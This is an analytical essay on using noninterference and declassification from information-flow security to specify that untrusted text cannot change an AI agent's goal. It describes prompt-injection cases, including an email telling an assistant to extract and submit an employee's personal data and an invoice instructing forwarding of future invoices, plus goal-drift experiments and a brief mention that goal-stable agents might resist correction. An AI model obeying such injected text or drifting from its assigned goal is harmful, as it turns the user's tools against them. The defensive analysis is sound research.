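# Noninterference as a specification of goal stability under adversarial inputs

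## What it would mean for untrusted text to leave an AI's goal unchanged

In computer security, a system has noninterference if changing one class of inputs, with all other inputs fixed, never changes a protected class of outputs. Computer scientists first used the property to define secrecy, requiring that secret inputs not affect what the public can see. The integrity version requires that untrusted inputs not affect outputs that people rely on. Researchers now apply this version to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read email, browse the web and spend money for a user. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. If their text is the untrusted input and the agent's goal is the protected output, noninterference would mean that nothing a stranger writes can change the goal.

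Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They care whether goals persist because an agent whose goals drift can do harm nobody asked for. However, Menon, Saebo and colleagues warn in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) that an agent may resist correction if its goals never drift.

### How an agent works

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a user by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any function that the surrounding program lets the model call, such as searching an inbox or making a payment. Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay an emailed invoice if it matches order 114, which was for 400 euros. The model receives this instruction, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, then writes a request to search the inbox.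 The program runs the search and adds the email to the text so far. The model reads the whole text again, including the email, and writes its next request, perhaps for a payment. The loop ends when the model reports back to the user without requesting another tool call.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

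where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $f$ is the language model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and what came back from them, and $M_t$ is whatever the agent remembers from past sessions. The tilde means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. The email is part of $\mathrm{Tr}$. Once the assistant has opened it, every later action can depend on it.

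The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that a template joins the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results end to end, distinguished only by special markers showing where each begins. Attention, the operation by which the model draws on earlier tokens, works the same way on an email as on the user's own words. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A programmer can send a customer's name to a database so that the database always treats it as a value and never as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from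 the tokens so far.

People can sort the inputs by source even if the model does not keep them apart. Trusted input consists of instructions from those entitled to set the agent's task, such as the user and the developer. Untrusted input is anything the agent reads that an attacker could have written, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) includes the results of tool calls. Siu and colleagues classify input by whether its source is authenticated, so the results of different tools can fall into different classes. In their example of a cooking assistant, the database of the user's pantry is an authenticated source, but a recipe blog is not.

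Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. The term dates from 2022. Early attacks could be as simple as a command pasted into a Wikipedia article. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a more recent one in an ordinary-looking office email about a restructuring. Between routine action items, the email contained a claim that the reader's AI assistant had full authorization to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". When a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about new employees, the attack worked half the time.

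Such attacks succeed much less often against newer models. Hofer and colleagues found that the better of two automated attacks succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and in about 5% against GPT-5. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose system card dates from July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. These results cover only the attacks that testers tried, whereas a noninterference-style specification would cover every text that anyone could write. David C doubts that a language model can ever offer that guarantee by itself, and would rather limit what the surrounding system allows a deceived model to do.

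### Three invoices

Consider three emails that the assistant might find in the inbox.

| Email | Contents | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A | An invoice for 400 euros | Pay it |
| B | An invoice for 450 euros | Leave it unpaid and tell the user |
| C | An invoice for 400 euros, and an instruction to forward all future invoices to the sender | Pay it and forward nothing |

All three are untrusted input. The assistant should nevertheless act differently on A and B, since the user asked it to let the amount on the invoice decide whether money moves. A ban on all influence from untrusted text over actions would therefore forbid correct behaviour: the assistant would have to treat A and B alike, and so either pay a wrong bill or refuse a right one. Its goal is the same in both cases, namely to pay the invoice if it matches the order. Email C is an attempt to change the goal. An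 assistant that starts forwarding invoices has taken on an aim that the user never gave it. (One that grew suspicious of C and held back the payment would also be acting differently than it did with A, but arguably for the sake of the original goal.)

This suggests a candidate specification. Informally, if the trusted input is fixed, the goal is the same whatever the untrusted input is. This is a claim about pairs of runs, so we can't establish that C changed the goal by looking only at the run in which C arrived. We also have to ask what the goal would have been if the user had made the same request with A in the inbox instead.

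Even this vague version of the specification is open to the objection that users often want an agent to pick up new aims from what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, when it finds that the issue depends on another and decides to summarise both. The text on the page has changed what the agent set out to do, and the user would probably be pleased. They think this differs from an attack in where the instruction came from and how large a change it made. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise accepts that agents often ought to follow new instructions, and calls for a deterministic mechanism to decide when doing so is safe. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models against prompt injection, narrows the problem instead. Its definition of prompt injection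 assumes that the agent knows which parts of its input are trusted, and excludes cases in which the agent should follow instructions in the data because they agree with the user's request.

Whether the GitLab agent's goal changed depends on how broadly one describes that goal. The goal may well have been to give the user a useful summary throughout, with the second issue only a means to it. But with a broad enough description, almost any change looks like a change of means.

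### What could stand for the goal

Siu and colleagues make a distinction much like the one in the invoice example, between task alignment (whether the agent pursues an authorised objective) and action alignment (whether each action serves that objective). To check either, they assume "oracle functions" that return the objective behind a prompt, an action or a series of actions, but they do not suppose that anyone can compute these functions perfectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues also observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that there is no accepted way to attribute goals to agents. Anyone testing the specification therefore has to choose something definite to compare between runs. Four candidates are the plan or tool calls, a learned reward function, a disposition seen in behaviour, and an internal representation.

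**The plan or tool calls.** *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) deals with agents that plan before they act. A trusted planner fixes the tool calls and outputs that the task requires, using only the user's request, before any untrusted content comes in. A monitor then allows or denies each call. If a plan may contain a condition ("if the amount is 400, pay"), the assistant has the same plan for all three emails, and that plan does not include forwarding invoices. The calls the assistant actually makes are a worse choice, because they differ between A and B. Plans can be written down and compared exactly, but this comparison can miss a lot. An invoice for 400 euros with a thief's account number on it would go through under an unchanged plan unless the plan also specified whom to pay. And the GitLab agent could not have listed its steps in advance, since it learned of the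 second issue only by reading the first.

**A learned reward function.** A reward function gives each outcome a score, and an agent that has one as its goal chooses actions that it expects to score well. A single function that rewards paying invoices that match their orders and penalises paying others favours paying A and refusing B. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a reward function from behaviour, but many functions usually fit the same behaviour. An assistant that pays A, refuses B and pays C without forwarding anything might be paying invoices that match their orders, or it might be paying anything up to 400 euros. Telling these apart would take a further test, such as an invoice for 300 euros with no matching order. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's reward function if the agent is a perfect maximiser and generalises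 perfectly to new situations, and if the observer sees everything and can design any environment for it. They think agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

**A disposition seen in behaviour.** One can also treat the goal as a pattern in what the agent does, without looking for a hidden function. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* and make no claims about the model's internals. Their agents manage a simulated stock portfolio under a system prompt that sets a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. Emails and news items then push for the opposite, here profit, without directly instructing the agent to change its goal. The main drift score is the share of the budget the agent puts into goal-aligned stocks without pressure, minus the share it puts there under pressure.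 This is close to the two-run comparison the specification requires. With a system prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions, on a scale where 1 is complete drift. A more emphatic prompt lowered them considerably.

Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test on newer models and found essentially no drift over 30 steps, except in GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model they tried. But when the newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several of them continued in the wrong direction. In a related test, some models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the stocks that no longer fitted it. Menon and colleagues count this as a form of goal drift, but the models could just as easily have kept the goal and failed to carry it out,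 and their behaviour alone doesn't show which happened. Arghal and colleagues found a similar ambiguity with an agent crossing a small grid to reach a target square. They placed a key on the grid that opened nothing, and the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. The key may have given the agent a second goal or merely distracted it. They also warn that a system with bad goals may behave well for as long as that serves those goals.

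This last worry is a reason to look for the goal in the model's internal representations. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of small programming tasks. They found that the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens, carry a signal for the task the model is about to do. The signal appears before the model starts writing the relevant code. Transplanting it into a program in another language usually makes the model carry out the same operation there, which is some evidence that the signal represents a goal and not just a prediction of the next few words.

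Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the task description and comparing it with the work done so far. It does not seem to store this goal and carry it along. Passing information from one token to a later one uses up a layer of the network, and the goal becomes readable only at about layer 40 of 64. A chain of such steps could preserve it for only some 24 tokens, but the researchers routinely saw it last beyond 30. To test their proposal, they took a broader set of 250 heads and, partway through a job, made them read the task description from a different prompt. The model switched to the other prompt's next task about 94% of the time.

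If the same is true of agents that read email, they work out their goal again at every stage instead of fixing it before they open the inbox. Once they have read an email, it is part of the text they work the goal out from. The experiments involved no attacker, so they don't show how easily an email could replace the task description.

The specification also cannot simply require the model's internal state to stay the same, because emails A and B must produce different states if the assistant is to tell 400 from 450. It would have to isolate the part of the state that concerns the task. *Get my drift?* (2024) partly does this. It describes prompt injection as "task drift" and detects it by comparing a model's internal activations before and after the model reads a retrieved text, since injected instructions leave a recognisable trace. But an assistant might register the instruction in email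 C, and so carry the trace, and still ignore it. Its activations would then indicate drift even though its tool calls had not changed.

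## 1977 to 1982: noninterference and its integrity version

An agent's plan is easier to write down and compare between runs than the other three things that could stand for its goal. The methods for making such comparisons are much older than AI agents and come from work on military computers shared by users with different clearances.

### Biba's integrity levels

Most of that work dealt with secrecy, but K. J. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, dealt with sabotage. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, so it can't be secret. But logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements.

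Biba counted a system as having integrity if people could trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code was a good one. An assistant that forwards invoices to a thief because its owner told it to would have integrity in this sense. Biba assumed that somebody had already checked that the system worked properly, and wanted to stop attackers from corrupting it afterwards. An attacker could corrupt it directly, by overwriting a protected file, or indirectly, by leaving bad data for a trusted program to read, as in prompt injection. Biba compared the direct attack to using a knife on someone and the indirect one to poisoning their food.

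The model gives an integrity level to every program and every file. Under each of Biba's three main policies, a program may write only to files at its own level or below. The policies differ in what happens when a program tries to read something less trustworthy than itself. Suppose the invoice assistant starts at a high level, emails have a low level, and only high-level programs can make payments.

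| Policy | When a program reads lower-level data | The invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | The program's level drops to that of the data | Reads the email and can then no longer pay |
| Ring | Nothing changes | Reads the email and can pay, but has to guard against bad data itself |
| Strict integrity | The system blocks the reading | Never reads the email |

"The Biba model" now usually refers to the strict policy. It reverses the military secrecy rules, under which a program may not read from more secret files or write to less secret ones. If $il$ is the integrity level, a program $s$ may read a file $o$ only if $il(s) \le il(o)$, and may write to it only if $il(o) \le il(s)$. If $s$ reads file $o_1$ and writes to file $o_2$, then $il(o_2) \le il(s) \le il(o_1)$. The same holds at every further step, so information can never reach a more trustworthy file than the one it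 started in.

Biba acknowledged that under the low-water mark policy, a program can lock itself out of files it needs to change and must start over to recover, and that the strict policy puts many files out of reach. Neither policy is much use for paying invoices, and the ring policy leaves the assistant about as exposed as having no policy. These rules fall short because they control access to data but not what a program does with it, so they apply equally to an assistant that reads the amount in an email and one that obeys the instruction below it.

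### Deleting one group's commands

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security in terms of noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. To make this exact, they described a system as a machine with sets of users, commands and possible states. One function gives the next state when a given user issues a given command, and another gives the output each user sees in each state.

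A history $w$ is a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it. Write $\mathrm{view}_u(w)$ for what user $u$ sees after the machine has run through $w$ from its initial state, and $P_G(w)$ for the history that remains after deleting every command issued by group $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with a group $G'$ if

$$\mathrm{view}_u(w) = \mathrm{view}_u(P_G(w))$$

for every history $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$.

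Suppose a machine has two users: Olga, who owns it, and Stan, a stranger. Its state is a task, initially "hold", and a count of messages, initially zero. The commands PAY and HOLD set the task if Olga issues them and do nothing if Stan does. The command MAIL adds one to the count, whoever issues it. Olga's screen shows the task, and Stan's shows the count. Stan does not interfere with Olga, because none of his commands can change the task.

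Now add a fourth command, RESET, which sets the task back to "hold" whoever issues it.

| Machine | History | Olga sees | Without Stan's commands | Olga sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three commands | Stan MAIL, Olga PAY, Stan HOLD | pay | Olga PAY | pay |
| With RESET | Stan RESET, Olga PAY | pay | Olga PAY | pay |
| With RESET | Olga PAY, Stan RESET | **hold** | Olga PAY | **pay** |

The last row alone shows that the second machine lacks noninterference. The row above it shows how a tester could miss this, since Stan's RESET does no damage if Olga issues her command afterwards.

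If Olga's screen also showed the message count, even the three-command machine would fail, because a single MAIL from Stan would change the count from 0 to 1. An owner who wants to read her mail must let strangers affect some of what she sees, so she can ask at most that they don't affect the task.

The definition applies to integrity as well as secrecy. For secrecy, one deletes the commands of users with high clearance and checks that users with low clearance see no difference. For integrity, one deletes the commands of untrusted users and checks that trusted users see no difference. Goguen and Meseguer give examples of both. In one, the commands for writing and deleting a certain file must have no effect on what a given user reads from it. In another, only a designated security officer can change what others are permitted to do.

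They also separated the policy, which is what a community requires of its system, from the model, which describes what the system does. Their procedure was to find out what the community needs, express this as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. They regarded only the last step as purely mathematical. Choosing the plan as a stand-in for an AI's goal belongs to the earlier steps, so no proof about the plan can show that it was the right choice.

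### Comparing two runs

Deleting commands works well when a system receives them one at a time. It is less natural for a program that starts with values in its memory, since a variable that holds an email always contains something, even if only an empty text. Later definitions therefore compare two runs that start with different values. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, state the version for integrity. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the contents of memory before two runs of the same program, and $m_1'$ and $m_2'$ the contents afterwards. Write $=_T$ if two memories agree on every trusted variable. The program has noninterference if, whenever both runs finish,

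$$m_1 =_T m_2 \implies m_1' =_T m_2'.$$

The integrity version requires runs that agree on trusted inputs to agree on trusted outputs. The secrecy version replaces "trusted" with "public". Birgisson and colleagues give the example of an aircraft, where data that enters the entertainment system must not affect the autopilot, but the autopilot may send the entertainment system an estimated time of arrival.

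For Olga's machine, the two forms are equivalent. If two histories contain the same commands from Olga, deleting Stan's commands from each leaves the same shortened history. If each history gives Olga the same view as its shortened version, then both give her the same view. Conversely, the two-run form compares all histories with the same commands from Olga, including any history and its shortened version.

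In the invoice example, the user's request and the order for 400 euros are trusted inputs, the email is an untrusted input, and the plan is the protected output. Suppose the assistant plans before it opens the inbox:

```
plan := make_plan(request, order)
```

The plan might be "find the invoice for order 114; if it is for 400 euros, pay the supplier's account on file; report back". The planner never receives the email, so the plan is the same whether the inbox holds email A, B, C or any other, and the assistant passes. The plan is allowed to change if the user asks about order 115 instead, because the two runs then have different trusted inputs. If the protected output were the payment, the assistant would fail, because it rightly pays when the inbox holds email A and not when it holds email B.

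Many agents plan, or replan, after reading:

```
plan := make_plan(request, order, email)
```

This program might still satisfy noninterference, but only if the planner returns the same plan for every possible email, not just for A, B and C. Noninterference also doesn't guarantee a good plan. A planner that always returns a plan to forward the user's invoices to a thief would satisfy it, which is why researchers later combined independence with requirements of invariance and correctness.

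### Labels and the flow of information

Nobody can compare every pair of runs, so in practice tools track where data came from. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) had already described a general way to do this. Every variable gets a label, and a flow relation determines which labels data may move between. The simplest scheme for integrity has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and forbids only the flow of untrusted data into trusted variables. If a program combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted.

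Labels can also be sets of marks. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A table combining medical and financial data carries both marks and may go only to places that accept both. For an agent, the marks could be sources, so a summary of a supplier's email and a web page would carry the label {supplier, web}, the smallest label that covers both. Denning called such an arrangement a lattice, meaning that any two labels have a smallest label above both and a largest label below both.

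Denning argued that the lattice follows from what it means for information to flow. For instance, if data may go from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, then a direct move from $a$ to $c$ must also be permissible, since a program could achieve the same thing by going through $b$. This makes checking much easier, because a sequence of statements respects the labels if each statement does. Goguen and Meseguer chose not to assume that flows are transitive, so their policies can let data pass from $a$ to $c$ only through an approved channel $b$. Declassification, the deliberate release of secret information, uses the same idea.

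Some flows are easy to spot. In an explicit flow, a program copies data or computes something from it:

```
payee := account_number_in_email
```

In an implicit flow, the data decides which branch of the program runs:

```
forward := false
if email_asks_for_copies then forward := true
```

The program copies nothing from the email into `forward`, which only receives the constants "true" and "false", but the final value of `forward` depends entirely on the email. If the email contains no request for copies, the second assignment never runs, and anyone who looks at `forward` can still tell that the request was absent. Denning and Denning (1977) give a short example in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*. Suppose $x$ is either 0 or 1, and a program sets $y$ to 1 and then changes it to 0 if $x$ is 0. At the end $y$ equals $x$, whether or not the change took place.

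The same thing happens outside programs. Suppose an assistant will pay on Friday unless the supplier emails to cancel. Even if no email arrives, the payment depends on the supplier, who could have stopped it.

This causes trouble for systems that update labels only when an assignment runs. Denning discusses a program by Fenton that gets around such a system:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
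if not c then b := true
```

Let `a` be untrusted and the constants trusted. Suppose a variable assigned inside a branch takes the label of the branch's condition.

| Value of `a` | After the first test | After the second test |
|---|---|---|
| true | `c` is still false and trusted | `b` becomes true and is trusted |
| false | `c` becomes true and untrusted | `b` is still false and trusted |

In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a`, yet its label is "trusted". The labels are wrong because part of the information flows through the assignment that does not run. Denning solved this by analysing the program's text beforehand, finding every variable that a branch could change, and updating its label at the end of the branch whether or not the assignment ran.

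To accept only secure programs, such an analysis must also reject some secure ones. Denning and Denning showed that no procedure can identify exactly the programs with forbidden flows, because it would also have to solve the halting problem, which means deciding for any program whether it ever finishes. Their own method rejects a program that copies secret data only if $x$ is both zero and not zero, even though that program can never copy the data.

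### Why one run is not enough

Noninterference is a requirement on pairs of runs, as the invoice emails showed. Some other security requirements can be checked by looking at each run by itself, such as the rule that a system never writes to the network after reading a file.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a system's whole set of runs. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. Another of the paper's examples is the requirement that response time average at most a second over all runs, which is a hyperproperty because no single slow response violates it.

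If a program is deterministic and always finishes, two runs are enough to show any violation of the two-run condition. Tools built for ordinary properties can then check noninterference, by a method that Clarkson and Schneider trace to earlier work. The method turns a claim about pairs of runs into a claim about single runs of a longer program, made by adding a second copy of the original with every variable renamed, so that `plan` becomes `plan'` and `email` becomes `email'`. The proof must show that `plan = plan'` at the end, assuming that the trusted inputs are equal but nothing about the two emails.

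Testing is much better at refuting noninterference than at establishing it. One pair of runs with the same request and different plans is enough to refute it. But Goguen and Meseguer observed that each of their assertions amounts to an infinite set of equations, one for every history. If we changed the three-command machine so that the task went back to "hold" when the count reached 1,000, every test with fewer than 1,000 messages would still pass.

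One can try every possible input only when there are few of them. The 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can form about $10^{198}$ texts of 100 characters, and emails can be far longer.

A proof has to rely on how the system works. Goguen and Meseguer suggested induction over the machine's commands, which means showing that the property holds for the empty history and that no further command can break it. This is easy for Olga's three-command machine, because it is clear from the rules that Stan's commands don't change the task. It is just as easy for a planner that never receives the email, but if the planner does receive it, the proof would have to cover the language model itself.

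### Runs that never finish

The two-run definition applies only when both runs finish, so it is called termination-insensitive noninterference. It allows untrusted data to determine whether a program finishes. An email that made the assistant loop forever while planning would not violate it. Birgisson and colleagues accept this gap because they consider the amount of information that can pass through it negligible in their setting.

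Researchers often defended the gap by saying that it leaks at most one bit, namely whether the program finished. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this holds only if the program produces no output along the way. Their counterexample counts upwards from zero:

```
for i = 0 to maximum
    output i
    if i = secret then loop forever
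```

The last number to appear is the secret. Tools based on Denning's ideas still accept the program, because the line that depends on the secret doesn't assign or output anything.

Askarov and colleagues proposed a definition that covers programs with output. For deterministic programs, it requires two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same outputs for as long as both continue, although one may stop before the other. They proved that an attacker can then do no better than the counting program, whose running time doubles with each extra bit of the secret, so the definition protects a long password much better than a four-digit PIN.

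The integrity version of the definition lets an email determine how far the assistant gets through its steps, but not what those steps are. This rules out adding a step, such as forwarding invoices, but allows the email to stop the assistant between making a payment and recording it. If an assistant orders boxes one at a time, someone who can freeze it with an email can choose how many boxes arrive. Small numbers are the dangerous ones here, so the slowness of counting gives little protection. It is debatable whether stopping an agent changes its goal, but doing so can clearly prevent the agent from achieving that goal.

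### Programs that use chance

All of this assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but a language model usually draws its output at random. Suppose a planner picks at random between "pay if the amount matches" and "ask the user first, then pay". Two runs with the same request and email could produce different plans, so the two-run condition would fail even though the email had no influence.

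Comparing only which plans are possible with each email is too weak a test, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. Their system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and the choice among the three is left open. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the system passes the test. But if it chooses each option a third of the time, its output matches the secret two times in three. A planner that sometimes followed a suggestion in an email could pass in the same way, as long as it sometimes chose the same plan without the suggestion.

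The comparison therefore has to be between probabilities. For all trusted inputs $t$, all untrusted inputs $u$ and $u'$, and every plan $p$, it should be the case that

$$\Pr(\text{plan} = p \mid t, u) = \Pr(\text{plan} = p \mid t, u').$$

A 2026 noninterference proof for agent programs uses a probabilistic definition of this kind. Such a definition makes testing harder, because a single pair of runs could produce different plans by chance. Testers have to run each input many times and compare how often each plan appears. A few dozen runs per email would usually reveal a shift in a plan's frequency from one third to two thirds, but detecting a shift from 33.3% to 33.4% would take millions.

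## 2001 to 2017: permitted exceptions to noninterference

Noninterference allows no influence at all, and few useful programs can meet that standard. For example, a login page compares a visitor's guess with a secret password and reports whether they match. If the guess is "lemon", the page accepts it when the password is "lemon" and rejects it when the password is "melon". These two runs have the same public input but different public outputs, so the page violates noninterference. Even a rejection reveals that the password isn't "lemon". To comply, the page would have to give the same answer whatever the password was, so it couldn't check passwords.

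Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, give other examples that need declassification, such as a program that publishes the average of some secret salaries and one that releases information after a customer pays for it. The invoice assistant has the same problem with integrity, since an amount written by a stranger must determine whether money is transferred. It needs endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for some purpose. A program that makes real use of either exception no longer satisfies noninterference, so its designers must specify how much influence is acceptable in some other way.

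Between 2001 and 2017, researchers developed these definitions for ordinary programs. They did not apply them to the goals of AI agents, so the invoice and recipe examples here go beyond their work.

### Four dimensions

Sabelfeld and Sands sorted the many existing proposals by four questions: what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They also suggested that the same questions apply to endorsement.

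| Dimension | Releasing a secret | Trusting a stranger's data |
|---|---|---|
| What | Only four digits of a card number | Only the amount on an invoice |
| Who | Only the card's owner decides | Only the user decides |
| Where | Only in the code that logs purchases | Only in the step that compares invoice and order |
| When | Only after a purchase | Only after a check of the sender's digital signature |

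A rule that covers only one dimension may give little protection. Suppose a rule lets a shop log up to four digits of a card number at each purchase but does not specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can pick different ones each time and learn all sixteen after four purchases.

Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "how" and "why" as dimensions. They concluded that the existing dimensions already cover how a program releases information, and that the reason for releasing it is for the program's designers to decide before anyone writes code.

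### What may have an influence

The simplest way to define a partial release is to list which secrets an observer must not be able to tell apart. Suppose a program may reveal whether a secret number is even, and nothing else. Then it must produce the same output for 4 as for 10, and the same for 3 as for 7, but it may treat 3 and 4 differently. In general, let $m \sim n$ mean that the observer must not distinguish $m$ from $n$, and let $s(m)$ be what the observer sees when the secret is $m$. The requirement is

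$$m \sim n \implies s(m) = s(n).$$

This is ordinary noninterference if all secrets are equivalent, but it allows the program to reveal everything if each secret is equivalent only to itself.

For the invoice assistant, we could call two emails equivalent if they state the same amount. Emails A and C are both for 400 euros, so the assistant must do the same thing with both. If it pays A and forwards nothing, it must also pay C and forward nothing. Email B is for 450 euros, so the assistant may leave it unpaid. This rule gives the right answer in all three cases without defining the assistant's goal.

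The rule is stricter than most users would want. The assistant can't warn the user about the instruction in C, because it gives no warning about A. The rule also assumes that every email states one amount. An email might give 400 euros in its heading and 450 in a table, with a note that the heading is out of date. If a language model decides which figure counts, the email can influence that decision too.

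*A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, introduced **delimited release**, which lets programmers mark the expressions whose values a program may reveal. These expressions are called escape hatches. If any two initial memories agree on all public variables and on the value of every escape hatch, the program must produce the same public results from both.

The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* show why it matters that the definition uses initial values. Suppose three people earn 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 euros, and a program may reveal only their average, which is 40,000. An attacker adds a line before the release:

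```
h2 := h1; h3 := h1
average := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)
```

The program now publishes 30,000, the first person's salary. Delimited release rejects the program because, if all three people had earned 40,000, the initial average would have been the same but the program would have published 40,000.

The slides also describe an attack on an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough for a purchase. If it holds 5 euros, a program can try to spend 4 (which succeeds and leaves 1), then 2 (which fails), then 1 (which succeeds). The total spent is exactly the wallet's original balance. Delimited release rejects this program as well.

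The definition is much weaker if an escape hatch carries too much information. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if a program may release $f(h)$, and $f$ is reversible, the definition also lets it release the secret $h$ itself. An agent's designers could create a similar problem by choosing "a summary of the email" as the permitted expression. Two emails with different malicious instructions might well have different summaries, in which case the definition would not require the agent to treat them alike.

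*Abstract Non-Interference* (Giacobazzi and Mastroeni, 2004) introduced **abstract noninterference**, which can also relax the requirement on outputs. The output may change as long as a chosen property of it stays the same. *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (Mastroeni, 2013) gives the example of a program that replaces a public number $x$ with $2xy^2$, where $y$ is secret. If $x$ is 3, the result is 6 when $y$ is 1 and 24 when $y$ is 2, which violates ordinary noninterference. But the result is always even, so someone who sees only whether it is odd or even learns nothing about $y$.

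In a simplified form, with trusted input $t$ and untrusted inputs $u$ and $u'$, the integrity version requires that

$$\phi(u) = \phi(u') \implies \rho(P(t,u)) = \rho(P(t,u')).$$

Here $P$ is the program, $\phi$ extracts the property of the untrusted input that is allowed to have an influence, and $\rho$ extracts the protected property of the output. If $\phi$ is constant, untrusted input must not affect the protected property.

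Mastroeni contrasts this approach, which names the property that may influence the result, with naming a property that must not. A rule that lets only the amount in an email influence an agent excludes everything else in the email, whereas a rule that blocks instructions would still let through a false statement, such as a claim that the supplier has changed banks.

### A goal as a property of behaviour

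Abstract noninterference can allow the assistant to act differently on A and B while its goal stays the same. Let the output be a record of the email and the assistant's actions. Let $\rho$ be "yes" if the record fits the goal "pay the invoice if it matches the order", and "no" otherwise.

| Email | What the assistant does | Fits the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A (400 euros) | Pays | Yes |
| B (450 euros) | Leaves it unpaid and tells the user | Yes |
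| C (400 euros and an instruction) | Pays and forwards nothing | Yes |
| B | Pays | No |
| C | Pays and forwards future invoices | No |

An assistant that behaves as in the first three rows passes the test on these emails, although its actions differ. One that pays A correctly but forwards invoices after reading C fails. The record has to include the email as well as the action, because paying fits the goal with A but not with B.

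Someone now has to judge every possible record, and anyone who can do that could check each run without comparing it with another. An assistant that is wrong every time would also pass the comparison, as it would under ordinary noninterference.

A single run rarely identifies one goal, so $\rho$ usually can't return the goal itself instead of a yes or no. Paying A fits both "pay matching invoices" and "pay every invoice", while leaving B unpaid fits both "pay matching invoices" and "pay nothing". If $\rho$ returned the set of all goals that fit the record, a perfectly behaved assistant would fail because it would produce different sets for A and B. To avoid this, the protected output has to cover what the assistant would do with every email, as a plan with conditions does. Abstract noninterference allows different payments under one goal, but we still need a way to define that goal.

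Mastroeni proposes one application close to prompt injection, namely code injection, in which a website or program runs an attacker's input as code. The analysis would identify the variables that injected code could manipulate without causing a forbidden flow. Mastroeni also acknowledges that abstract noninterference was still far from practical use.

### Four principles for definitions

Because there were so many definitions, Sabelfeld and Sands suggested four principles for checking whether a definition is sensible. They illustrated the principles mostly with definitions that violate them.

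**Semantic consistency** means that replacing code that releases nothing with equivalent code should not change whether a program counts as secure. A definition called admissibility can allow a program to release a secret $h$ only through a function $f$. If $f$ returns its input unchanged, releasing $f(h)$ is the same as releasing $h$, but admissibility accepts the first and rejects the second.

**Conservativity** means that a program with no declassification should count as secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. Consider this line, where `h` is secret and `l` is public:

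```
if h > h then l := 0
```

The assignment never runs, because its condition requires a number to be greater than itself, so the program leaks nothing. A definition by Chong and Myers still rejects the program, because the definition relies on an automatic check that, like Denning and Denning's, rejects some secure programs.

**Monotonicity of release** means that marking more information for release should never make a secure program insecure. A policy that allows a program to declassify either an encrypted message or its key, but not both, violates this principle. Suppose a program declassifies the key and also contains a declassification of the message that reveals nothing. The program breaks the policy, but deleting the declassification of the message would make it comply.

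**Non-occlusion** means that a permitted release must not hide other leaks. Delimited release fails here:

```
if true then l := h * h
else l := declassify(h * h)
```

The second line never runs, but it makes `h * h` an escape hatch for the whole program, so the definition accepts the unmarked leak in the first line.

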